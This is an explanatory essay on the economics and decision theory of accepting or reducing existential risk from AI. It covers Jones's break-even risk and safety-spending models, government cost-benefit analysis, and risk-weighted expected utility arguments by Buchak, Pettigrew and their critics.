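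The upper limit may not stay where Jones puts it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited money buys a better life now than it could have bought a thousand years ago, because people have since invented better things to buy. If inventions that AI made possible doubled the limit from 7 to 14, infinite income would be worth 700, and the break-even risk at a γ of 2 would rise from 7.1% to 54%. Jones's low figures therefore depend both on extra money mattering less to richer people and on AI inventing nothing that money can't already buy.

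### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk at a γ of 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%, a far bigger change than infinite income makes. A lower death rate adds years rather than making any single year better, and Jones counts each added year in full, apart from the discounting. Future years now lose weight at 1.5% a year instead of 2%, so together they are worth 66.7 years at full weight instead of 50. Someone who gained nothing else from AI would still accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. The last two columns of the table therefore settle near 25% as γ rises and the income gains stop mattering.

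Jones says mortality gains and extinction risk are in the same units. A person loses the same years whether cancer or AI kills them, so a lower risk from cancer can make up for a higher risk from AI. This depends on counting the 150th year of a life as much as the 50th. If extra years also lose value, as in the later versions of Bostrom's model, the gain is smaller.

*The Paradox of Doom* gives another reason to doubt that the two risks are interchangeable. People can partly make up for individual deaths by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. Jones's equivalence works well for someone who cares about their own survival, but less well for anyone who wants a family, a country or a species to continue.

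### Discounting and the number of births

The discount rate has no effect on the decision in Jones's switch-off model, although disputes about extinction often depend on it. In the model, AI improves every future year by the same proportion and extinction removes every future year, so discounting reduces the gain and the loss by the same factor. Ord proves that this holds for any pattern of discounting, population or later extinction risk, provided that building AI changes none of them.

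Halving the death rate breaks that condition because it changes how many people are alive in the future. The discount rate then greatly affects the break-even risk, as the results for infinite income at a γ of 2 show.

| | Jones's standard discounting | Much lower discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite income | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 30% | 91% |

In the top row, caring more about the future lowers the break-even risk, as most longtermists would expect. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum utility, so infinite income mostly benefits the early years, which count for little beside an immense future. As discounting of the future approaches zero, so does the break-even risk.

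In the bottom row, the same change in discounting raises the break-even risk to 91%. In Jones's low-discounting case, future years lose weight at only 0.55% a year without AI, so together they are worth 182 years at full weight. Halving the death rate lowers the annual loss by half a percentage point, to 0.05%, which makes the future worth 2,000 years. Success therefore makes the future 11 times as valuable, so someone maximizing expected value should accept the risk unless the chance of extinction is above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

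Most of that elevenfold gain comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed as a percentage of the population, so if fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population grew no faster than before, the break-even risk would return to 3.1%, because the model counts total years of life regardless of who lives them, and that total would not increase.

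Jones anticipates the worry about births and offers a different example, in which the same number of people are born every year and there is no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the break-even risk is 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

The revised model gives an even lower figure. Houlden explains that Jones now uses one discount rate for a person's own later years and a separate social rate for the lives of later generations. If people discount their own future by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy makes each life a third more valuable, however much society cares about people born later. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), therefore put the break-even risk at about 25% when γ is 3 and mortality halves, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The slides give 33% for log utility and 2% or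 less for a γ of 2 or 3 when AI brings only growth. The 91% figure is best read as a warning about how much a fixed birth rate can affect the result over a very long period.

harsimony objects to the fixed birth rate for the opposite reason. An AI that doubled lifespans and made everyone rich could surely affect how many children people have, and it might also create digital minds that deserve to be counted. In Jones's working-paper model the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify certain extinction. harsimony therefore tries versions in which extra people, like extra income, add less and less value. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when every extra person counts fully and 36% when only the logarithm of the population counts. With a more steeply diminishing value it is 8%. These figures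 depend on arbitrary choices, such as setting the starting population to 1, but they show that a total utilitarian can't settle on an acceptable risk by choosing a γ for income alone.

### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

The switch-off model also assumes that incomes never grow while the AI is off, whereas Houlden lets them grow by 2% a year. If AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI with almost-log utility falls from 37 years to 15. At a γ of 2 and a discount rate of 2%, people should never switch the AI on, because ordinary growth will bring most of the possible gain without the danger.

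Houlden then examines a six-month pause for safety research, this time assuming that AI brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause does more good than harm only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction. In the most favourable case, the pause adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future. In others, it subtracts around 0.4% because the growth arrives later.

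A longer pause can look better, since half a year gives safety research little time. Houlden next lets people choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by roughly a tenth for each year they wait. A five-year pause would cut it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In the original results, people with a high γ did best with no pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had compared only pauses of similar length, so it missed better ones of very different length. The corrected results include worthwhile pauses that the published ones left out.

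The correction makes sense because people with a high γ gain little from getting rich quickly and would lose nearly everything in a catastrophe, so they should be patient. In Houlden's set-up, with a γ of 2, a discount rate of 2% and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best pause is about 15 years.

All these calculations treat a world without advanced AI as free of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, halting progress is dangerous too. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer, which makes them more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

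In Jones's fuller model, even a small risk of extinction from other causes can change how much AI risk is worth accepting. Suppose γ is 2 and that without AI there is a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, which a successful AI would remove. The break-even risk for 10% growth then roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI would leave the other dangers as they are, the break-even risk stays near 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports building AI only to the extent that AI, and not some slower or narrower technology, would remove the other dangers.

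### What a lower risk is worth

Jones's second question is how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that it will arrive. The answer depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Researchers estimate it by asking people directly, or by looking at what they spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

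Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill around 0.3% of people. Nobody has shown, however, that 4% was the right amount.

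The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety research might remove only part of it. To allow for this, suppose people have an income of y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. Let δ(x) be the chance of extinction after they have spent x, and V the value today of the rest of their lives. They want to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption, so u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing s for the share of income that goes to safety gives

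s / (1 − s) = [−δ′(x) × x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [V / (u′(c) × c)]

The right side is the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the risk, multiplied by the value of life. Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01 and assumes the risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years' consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so safety spending should be at least about 1.8% of GDP, even without counting future generations.

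Jones then solves a more detailed version. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. At most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best spending level to 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises it to 29.5%. More effective safety work lowers it to 12.5%, because people can then remove most of the avoidable risk for less.

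Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both.

These percentages look too high, even by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 180 years' income, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years' income. The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The detailed model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but compares it with spending that continues for ten years, without converting one into the other.

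With the conversion, each dollar of safety spending in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The rough figure of 1.8% would also become a share of one year's GDP, spread over the decade. Spending would be worthwhile again if the risk were higher or if people cared about future generations.

| Risk of extinction without safety spending | Best spending after the conversion |
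|---|---|
| 1% | nothing |
| 1%, counting one future generation | about 2.5% of GDP a year |
| 5% | about 8% of GDP a year |
| 10% | about 16% of GDP a year |

In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. People who agree with those estimates still have a strong selfish reason to spend heavily. For people who put the risk at 1%, the selfish argument is much weaker than Jones suggests, unless safety research is cheaper or more effective than in the baseline. The first few billion dollars might well reduce risk more than Jones assumes, since so few people do this work now.

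### A government's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley reach a more modest conclusion with the same kind of reasoning. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They believe this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

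An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate officials use, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the plan would be worth its cost to them even if future people counted for nothing.

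Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic counts the whole cost against the whole benefit, so it avoids the problem in Jones's detailed model. The uncertain part is their assumption that the plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and accept that the plan would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic.

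Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's plan would go to preventing pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which by their estimates would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. The full $400 billion is about 0.13% of American GDP a year, far below the percentages in Jones's model. But the plan covers specific projects they think are worthwhile, and they don't claim that spending should stop there.

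They also argue that governments should not base this spending on longtermism. If the loss of future generations mattered overwhelmingly, a government would have to keep taxing people and cutting pensions and medical care for even minute reductions in risk. It might pay scientists to abandon any slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents never left. Voters would not support this for long. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis could keep their support and, Shulman and Thornley think, would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

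### Taking the gamble and paying to improve it

Someone can accept Jones's gamble and still want to spend a great deal on making it safer. Take a society with a γ of 2 that expects AI to bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. Its break-even risk is 29%, so it should go ahead at a risk of 10% if the only alternative is never to build. But success is worth about 458 units of utility in Jones's model, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth 4.6, or more than four and a half years of today's consumption per person. (Actual payments would have to be smaller, since people feel each further sacrifice more.)

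Ord argues that a high break-even risk doesn't justify a dangerous launch when a safer one is possible. Someone dying of thirst might reasonably pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but would be foolish to do so next to a shop that sells one for a dollar. *The Economics of p(doom)* supports this point even in the case most favourable to building, where utility has no upper limit and taking the risk can be worthwhile. The planner in its model would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk first.

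The companies that build AI have weaker reasons to pay for safety. If a safety measure delays a product, the company bears the cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to the other 8 billion people whose lives are at risk. Jones told Gilson that the labs also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects its rivals to continue regardless, so it might as well race too. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research.

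## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A high γ makes people cautious about AI because extra income adds little to an already comfortable life. Someone who values each extra gain as much as the last can still refuse a gamble because they care more about avoiding the worst outcome than reaching the best one. Unlike diminishing marginal utility, this kind of caution changes the weight each outcome gets instead of its value, so the person no longer goes by expected value.

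Pettigrew illustrates the idea with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, which she thinks are equally likely. The gamble has an expected value of 50 species, so she should take it if she goes by expected value alone. Choosing the certain 49 still seems reasonable, and diminishing returns can't be the reason, because she enjoys her two-hundredth species as much as her first.

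### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a rule that permits Sheila's choice. The rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the value of the worst outcome, since the chooser will do at least that well whatever happens. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, and probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the formula is

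u1 + r(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2)

The risk function r turns probabilities into weights, rising from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25% and a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%. The chooser still believes the chances are 50% and 10%, but cares less about improvements that may not happen.

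With r(p) = p², Sheila's gamble is worth 0.25 × 100, or 25 species, so she should take the certain 49. A much milder risk function would lead to the same choice, because r(0.5) only has to be below 0.49.

Diminishing utility could produce the same figure. If Sheila's utility were the square root of the number of species she had seen, and she had seen none before, the gamble would again be worth 25 certain species. But if she had already seen 1,000, the gamble would be worth about 49.4 extra species, because the square-root curve is nearly straight there, and she should take it. If she instead enjoys every species equally and uses r(p) = p², the gamble is still worth 25 extra species.

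The best-known evidence that people choose this way is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, which Mogensen (2022) sets out in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. People typically prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also typically prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite, so expected utility can't explain both. Buchak's rule can explain both, for instance if r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the money. Some defenders of expected utility reply that people want to avoid the regret of turning down a sure million and getting nothing, and that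 this regret should count as part of the outcome's value.

Another objection is that Sheila's caution can guarantee her fewer species than gambling would. Suppose she must also choose between a third reserve, with 49 other species for certain, and a fourth, with 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. She gets 98 species if she plays safe both times, but exactly 100 if she gambles both times, because one of the gambles must succeed. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will compare the totals and take both gambles. If she doesn't know, he sees nothing wrong with the rule, since people who follow expected utility can also accept a losing pair of bets when they learn something new in between.

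### How risk weighting changes the break-even risk

Buchak's rule lowers the break-even risk for the choice between building superintelligence and never building it. If p* is the ordinary break-even risk and r(p) = p², the break-even risk under her rule is 1 − √(1 − p*). The table applies this formula to earlier examples in which not building is worth 40.

| Value of success | Value of catastrophe | Break-even risk by expected value | Break-even risk with r(p) = p² |
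|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (Bostrom's simplest model) | 0 | 97% | 83% |
| 400 | 0 | 90% | 68% |
| 400 | −400 | 45% | 26% |
| 44 | 0 | 9% | 5% |

Even with these large reductions, someone who values success at 400 should build at a risk of 20%, and someone who values it at 44 should still refuse. Their disagreement about how much AI could improve life matters more than their attitude to risk. Attitude to risk changes the decision when the risk lies between the two break-even figures, as 30% does in the third row.

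Not building AI may also be a gamble. Its value of 40 could be the average of an 80% chance of 50 and a 20% chance of 0, perhaps because of nuclear war. Risk weighting would then lower that value to 32. If success is worth 400 and catastrophe 0, the break-even risk of catastrophe would rise from 68% to 72%. A cautious person who thinks the world is dangerous without AI therefore has less reason to refuse to build it.

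The rule also supports 80,000 Hours' reluctance to bet the world on a 51% chance of doubling its value. With r(p) = p², the bet is worth 0.51² × 2, or 0.52, compared with 1 for keeping the world as it is.

### Survival as a gamble

So far extinction has been the outcome that cautious people most want to avoid. Extra weight on the worst outcome has a very different effect if humanity might survive into a future worse than extinction. Suppose a happy future is worth +1, extinction 0 and a miserable future −1, and that survival has a 60% chance of turning out happy and a 40% chance of turning out miserable. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, so survival is better than extinction. With r(p) = p², its value is

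−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

and extinction is better. Nobody has changed their mind about how likely misery is or how bad it would be.

The ranking reverses again when the chance of a happy future rises above about 71%, because 0.71² is just over a half. With the milder function p^1.5, the threshold is 63%. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is near the limit of reasonable caution. A function p^k with that level of caution has a threshold of about 76%. People who think survival has a 90% chance of turning out well should therefore prefer it to extinction at any level of caution Buchak considers reasonable, provided that misery is no worse than happiness is good.

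Pettigrew's argument against longtermism uses a more detailed model. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he describes four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but much shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
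| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can keep the money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. In each case, the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

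By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is the best choice. A donation to it adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation, because it raises the probability of the long happy future 100 times as much as that of the long miserable one. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation, which aims to end humanity, removes about as many. If the donor's risk function is p^1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. A donor with this function isn't extremely cautious. In Sheila's place, they would value an even chance of 100 species as much as a guaranteed 35.

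The reversal happens because the risk function gives more weight to small chances of the worst outcomes than to small chances of the best ones. The long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, but its weight is only about three in 100 million. The long miserable future has a probability of one in 10 million, and its weight rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future gets about five times the weight despite being a hundred times less likely, so a donation that makes both futures slightly more likely does more harm than good.

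The result therefore depends on the long happy future being a remote possibility. If the miserable future stays 100 times less likely than the happy one, a donor with the function p^1.5 switches back to the Happy Future Fund once the probability of the long happy future exceeds one in 10,000. That threshold rises to about 1% with p², and to between 5% and 6% at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution. Thornley's digest of the case for strong longtermism assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. If nearly all of that chance were of a happy future, the donor with p^1.5 would try to prevent extinction, but the donor with p² would not. The starting probability of extinction hardly affects the ranking, though people argue about it far more.

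Pettigrew also considers whether changing the values assigned to the possible futures would restore the usual advice. Counting animals and digital minds doesn't help, because it adds beings who might suffer as well as beings who might flourish. Art, science and other achievements might help, since a happy future would contain them and a miserable one would contain nothing equally bad to offset them. They would have to make the happy future two or three times as valuable to restore the usual advice for a donor with the function p^1.5, and eight or nine times as valuable for one with p^1.6. Someone might also value the existence of intelligent beings however badly their lives go. But Pettigrew thinks such beings matter because of what they could do and become, and in the miserable future they never fulfil that potential.

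An early version of the argument, *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), applies it to AI. Safety researchers who imagine terrible uses of AI in order to prevent them might give bad actors a blueprint. The essay leaves out the mediocre future and supposes that £100 for the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of a happy future twice as much as that of a miserable one. It then concludes that even donors who are only slightly risk-averse should prefer the Quiet End Foundation. This conclusion is too strong, because with r(p) = p², the Happy Future Fund is still the better choice whenever the happy future is more than twice as likely as extinction.

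The 2021 essay rejects the conclusion that we should end humanity and asks readers to find the mistake. In January 2022 Pettigrew could not find a mistake but hoped there was one, and in later versions he is agnostic about what to conclude. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists, who ask people to follow an expected-value calculation even when the recommended action seems strange. He changes only the calculation's rule for handling risk and reaches a conclusion that almost nobody would accept. Longtermists can answer by defending expected value as the only correct rule, or by giving up the assumption that the best action depends only on total happiness. Either way, they have to defend something the original calculation took for granted.

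### If extinction is the worst outcome

Buchak reaches a different result with the same decision rule. She compares three kinds of charity. "Existential insurance" lowers a small chance of something terrible, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. An "existential lottery ticket" raises a small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other planets. A steady programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, is almost certain to do a modest amount of good.

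Suppose there is a 5% chance of a terrible outcome worth −100, a 5% chance of a wonderful one worth +100, and a 90% chance of an ordinary one worth 0. Each donation in the table adds 1 to the expected value.

| Donation | Effect | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Chance of the terrible outcome falls from 5% to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady programme | The ordinary outcome improves from 0 to about 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
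| Existential lottery ticket | Chance of the wonderful outcome rises from 5% to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

Risk aversion nearly doubles the value of the insurance and removes almost all the value of the lottery ticket. Pettigrew notes that Buchak drew a similar conclusion in a 2019 lecture. She argued that we should put preventing extinction ahead of improving the health of people alive now, but put improving their health ahead of trying to raise the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

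The difference between Buchak's result and Pettigrew's depends on whether extinction is the worst possible outcome. If it is, lowering the probability of extinction shifts that probability to a better outcome, which is an improvement under every risk function. Without the long miserable future in Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund would be the best choice for every donor, however cautious. Pettigrew's donors also want insurance, but against misery, and they accept a lower chance of human survival to get it. Even a tiny chance of a miserable future can make this difference, as it does in his model.

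For someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome, giving it extra weight strengthens the case for AI safety research and weakens the case for rushing to build superintelligence in the hope of a glorious future. For someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than extinction, the case for a safety project depends on which of the two it makes less likely. A method that keeps AI under its owners' control could reduce the risk of extinction but also make a dictator harder to remove.

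Buchak's rule also gives donors a reason to spread their money. Suppose each $100 given to a charity does either one or two units of good, with even chances. Giving $200 to one charity has an expected value of 3 but a risk-weighted value of 2.5 if r(p) = p². If a second charity succeeds exactly when the first one fails, giving $100 to each produces 3 units for certain. Two medical research programmes based on opposing theories of a disease might be related this way, as might two approaches to AI safety. The advantage is clearest for very large donors. A small donor adds to what everyone else gives, and if most of that money already goes to one charity, the best way to hedge is to give everything to the other.

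Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves can count against insurance. Suppose nobody knows whether the donation lowers the chance of the terrible outcome by nothing, by two percentage points or by something in between. Buchak considers donors who average the most pessimistic and most optimistic estimates, giving more weight to the pessimistic one. If they give it three-quarters of the weight and otherwise go by expected value, the insurance is worth only 0.5 to them, half as much as the steady programme. If they also use r(p) = p², it is worth 0.96, still slightly less than the steady programme. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion therefore pull in opposite directions on AI safety, where estimates of what the work achieves are very uncertain. (Rethink Priorities includes both attitudes in its own models, using Buchak's rule for the first, in *How can risk aversion affect your cause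 prioritization*.)

### Whose attitude to risk should count

Sheila risks only her own enjoyment, whereas a donor or a government takes risks for other people. Snowden (2015) argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason …?* that this kind of risk aversion is unjustified for someone with purely altruistic preferences. If that is right, a donor who cares only about doing good should maximize expected value even if they would choose the safe reserve for themselves.

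Pettigrew takes the opposite view, using a mountaineering example. Eight hikers are roped together, and their leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope or turn back. She can't consult the others. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though five would go on. He concludes that anyone whose choice might harm other people should combine those people's attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are fairly risk-averse, so on his view even a donor who likes risk might have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

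Buchak's own principle is stricter. Under it, people choosing for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen describes her supporting example, in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make intensely painful. Ice would leave some pain either way. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Pettigrew objects that her principle would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious decide the matter. He also thinks a government can be justified in building nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would refuse the risk.

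Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that either principle explains the mountaineering case. They suggest that the leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is in general. Their explanation also suits AI better, because Häggström's complaint was that nobody had asked the public, and estimating the public's risk aversion would not answer it.

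The principle becomes harder to apply when a choice affects which people will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The principle implies that the parent should have chosen differently in either case, because the cautious child's attitude to risk supports waiting for the safe option, while the risk-loving child's attitude supports taking the gamble.

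One possible solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people it would produce. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this principle can recommend a worse life. Suppose a child is equally likely to be happy or unhappy wherever the family lives, and that life in the suburbs is slightly better either way. Children raised in the suburbs become cautious, and those raised in the city become risk-loving. A risk-lover values the even chance more highly, so the principle implies that the parent should move to the city, even though the child would have the same odds of a slightly worse life. Decisions about AI could shape the attitudes of everyone born afterwards, so the principle could recommend worse lives for a vast number of people.

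Mogensen's objection is about how to combine people's attitudes to risk, and it applies even when everyone involved already exists. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function p², so a 0.5 chance of gaining something gets a weight of 0.25. One method is to add up welfare first and then consider the risk. The total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so there is no risk to consider and flipping is better. The other method is to work out what the flip is worth to each person and then add. It is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, so the sum falls from 10 to 5.5 and not flipping is better.

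Mogensen argues that only the second method respects people's attitudes to risk, since both people would refuse the flip. Pettigrew uses the first because he is addressing utilitarians, who can't turn down a guaranteed increase in total welfare. If Mogensen is right, Pettigrew can't justify the first method as respecting people's attitudes to risk, and he can't switch to the second because utilitarians would reject it.

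The second method also fails when it is uncertain who will exist, because a person who might never be born has no welfare in some of the outcomes. Mogensen considers a repair that first calculates how much each possible population's prospects would be worth to its members, then applies the risk function again across populations. In his example, adding one person with a life worth living to a single possible outcome lowers the total value from about 6.7 to 4.6, although it harms nobody. With the extra person, two outcomes contain the same population, so the repair merges them and penalises the same risk twice. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem but leave out nearly everyone in the long-term future.

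Mogensen has good objections to the claim that everybody must choose cautiously on behalf of future people, as do Kowalczyk and Venkatesh. Pettigrew's simpler argument doesn't depend on that claim. It still implies that a risk-averse donor who relies on their own attitude to risk should hasten extinction, unless Snowden is right that altruists should not be risk-averse or the long happy future is more likely than Pettigrew assumes.

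### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Even a very cautious donor has better options than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people who fear a miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. In the earlier example, survival has a 40% chance of being miserable and is worth −0.28 to someone with r(p) = p². Moving ten percentage points from misery to extinction raises the value of humanity's prospects to −0.15, and moving them to a happy future instead raises it to −0.02. The second change is better under every risk function, because a happy future is better than extinction.

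A supporter of extinction could reply that misery is hard to prevent and might return later, while extinction rules it out permanently. But nobody knows how to end humanity peacefully. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, accepts that it will fail, since everyone would have to comply and nobody could have a child by accident. The methods that might work include nuclear or biological war and a reckless race to build advanced AI. Each could leave survivors in a much worse world, and AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. Trying to avoid the miserable future could therefore make it more likely.

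Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that following Buchak's rule can mean rejecting a chance to eliminate a gamble that the rule ranks below extinction. Suppose civilisation has a 70% chance of producing a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of producing a dystopia worth −100, and the result will be the same on Earth and on one other planet. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2, just below the value of extinction, because 70% is just under the 71% threshold. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet still faces the gamble, so the total is −2. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to end civilisation on both planets, which would eliminate the gamble entirely. Yet under the rule, waiting is worth −15.5, so immediate extinction is better.

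The middling outcome, in which both planets end up empty, causes this result. It reduces the weight of the best outcome from 49% to 12%, but the weight of the worst only from 51% to 28%. Someone who wanted only to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait and help the other planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule.

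## Small chances of making a difference

Buchak's rule ranks the ways the whole world might turn out. Many donors also care about what their own money does, and the chance that one donation prevents an AI catastrophe can be tiny even if the catastrophe is as likely as AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a one-in-a-trillion chance for a $100 donation assumes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. With a 10% risk, the donation would be a hundred times as likely to prevent the catastrophe, but the chance would still be only one in 10 billion.

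Critics sometimes call AI safety a "Pascal's mugging", meaning a request for money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A common reply is that the chance of doom isn't tiny. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply uses the wrong probability, because what matters is the chance that paying makes a difference. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the chance that paying the stranger changes anything is practically zero.

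Thornley still thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, because almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Such connections are a reason to think the chance is far better than the stranger's, but nearly everybody has them, so they can't show that any particular person's chance is large. A commenter added that small chances of preventing doom come with small chances of causing it. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing one lowers the risk by only one in 10 million.

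Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that nobody should raise this worry about chances of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against dangers that remote. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one airline flight in a million, yet airlines train every pilot to handle it, and most people admire the pilots who practise diligently. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion of safety work averts one catastrophe in a hundred, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, then a $1 million donation has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, which just meets Lewis's threshold. A $100 donation falls short of it by a factor of 10,000.

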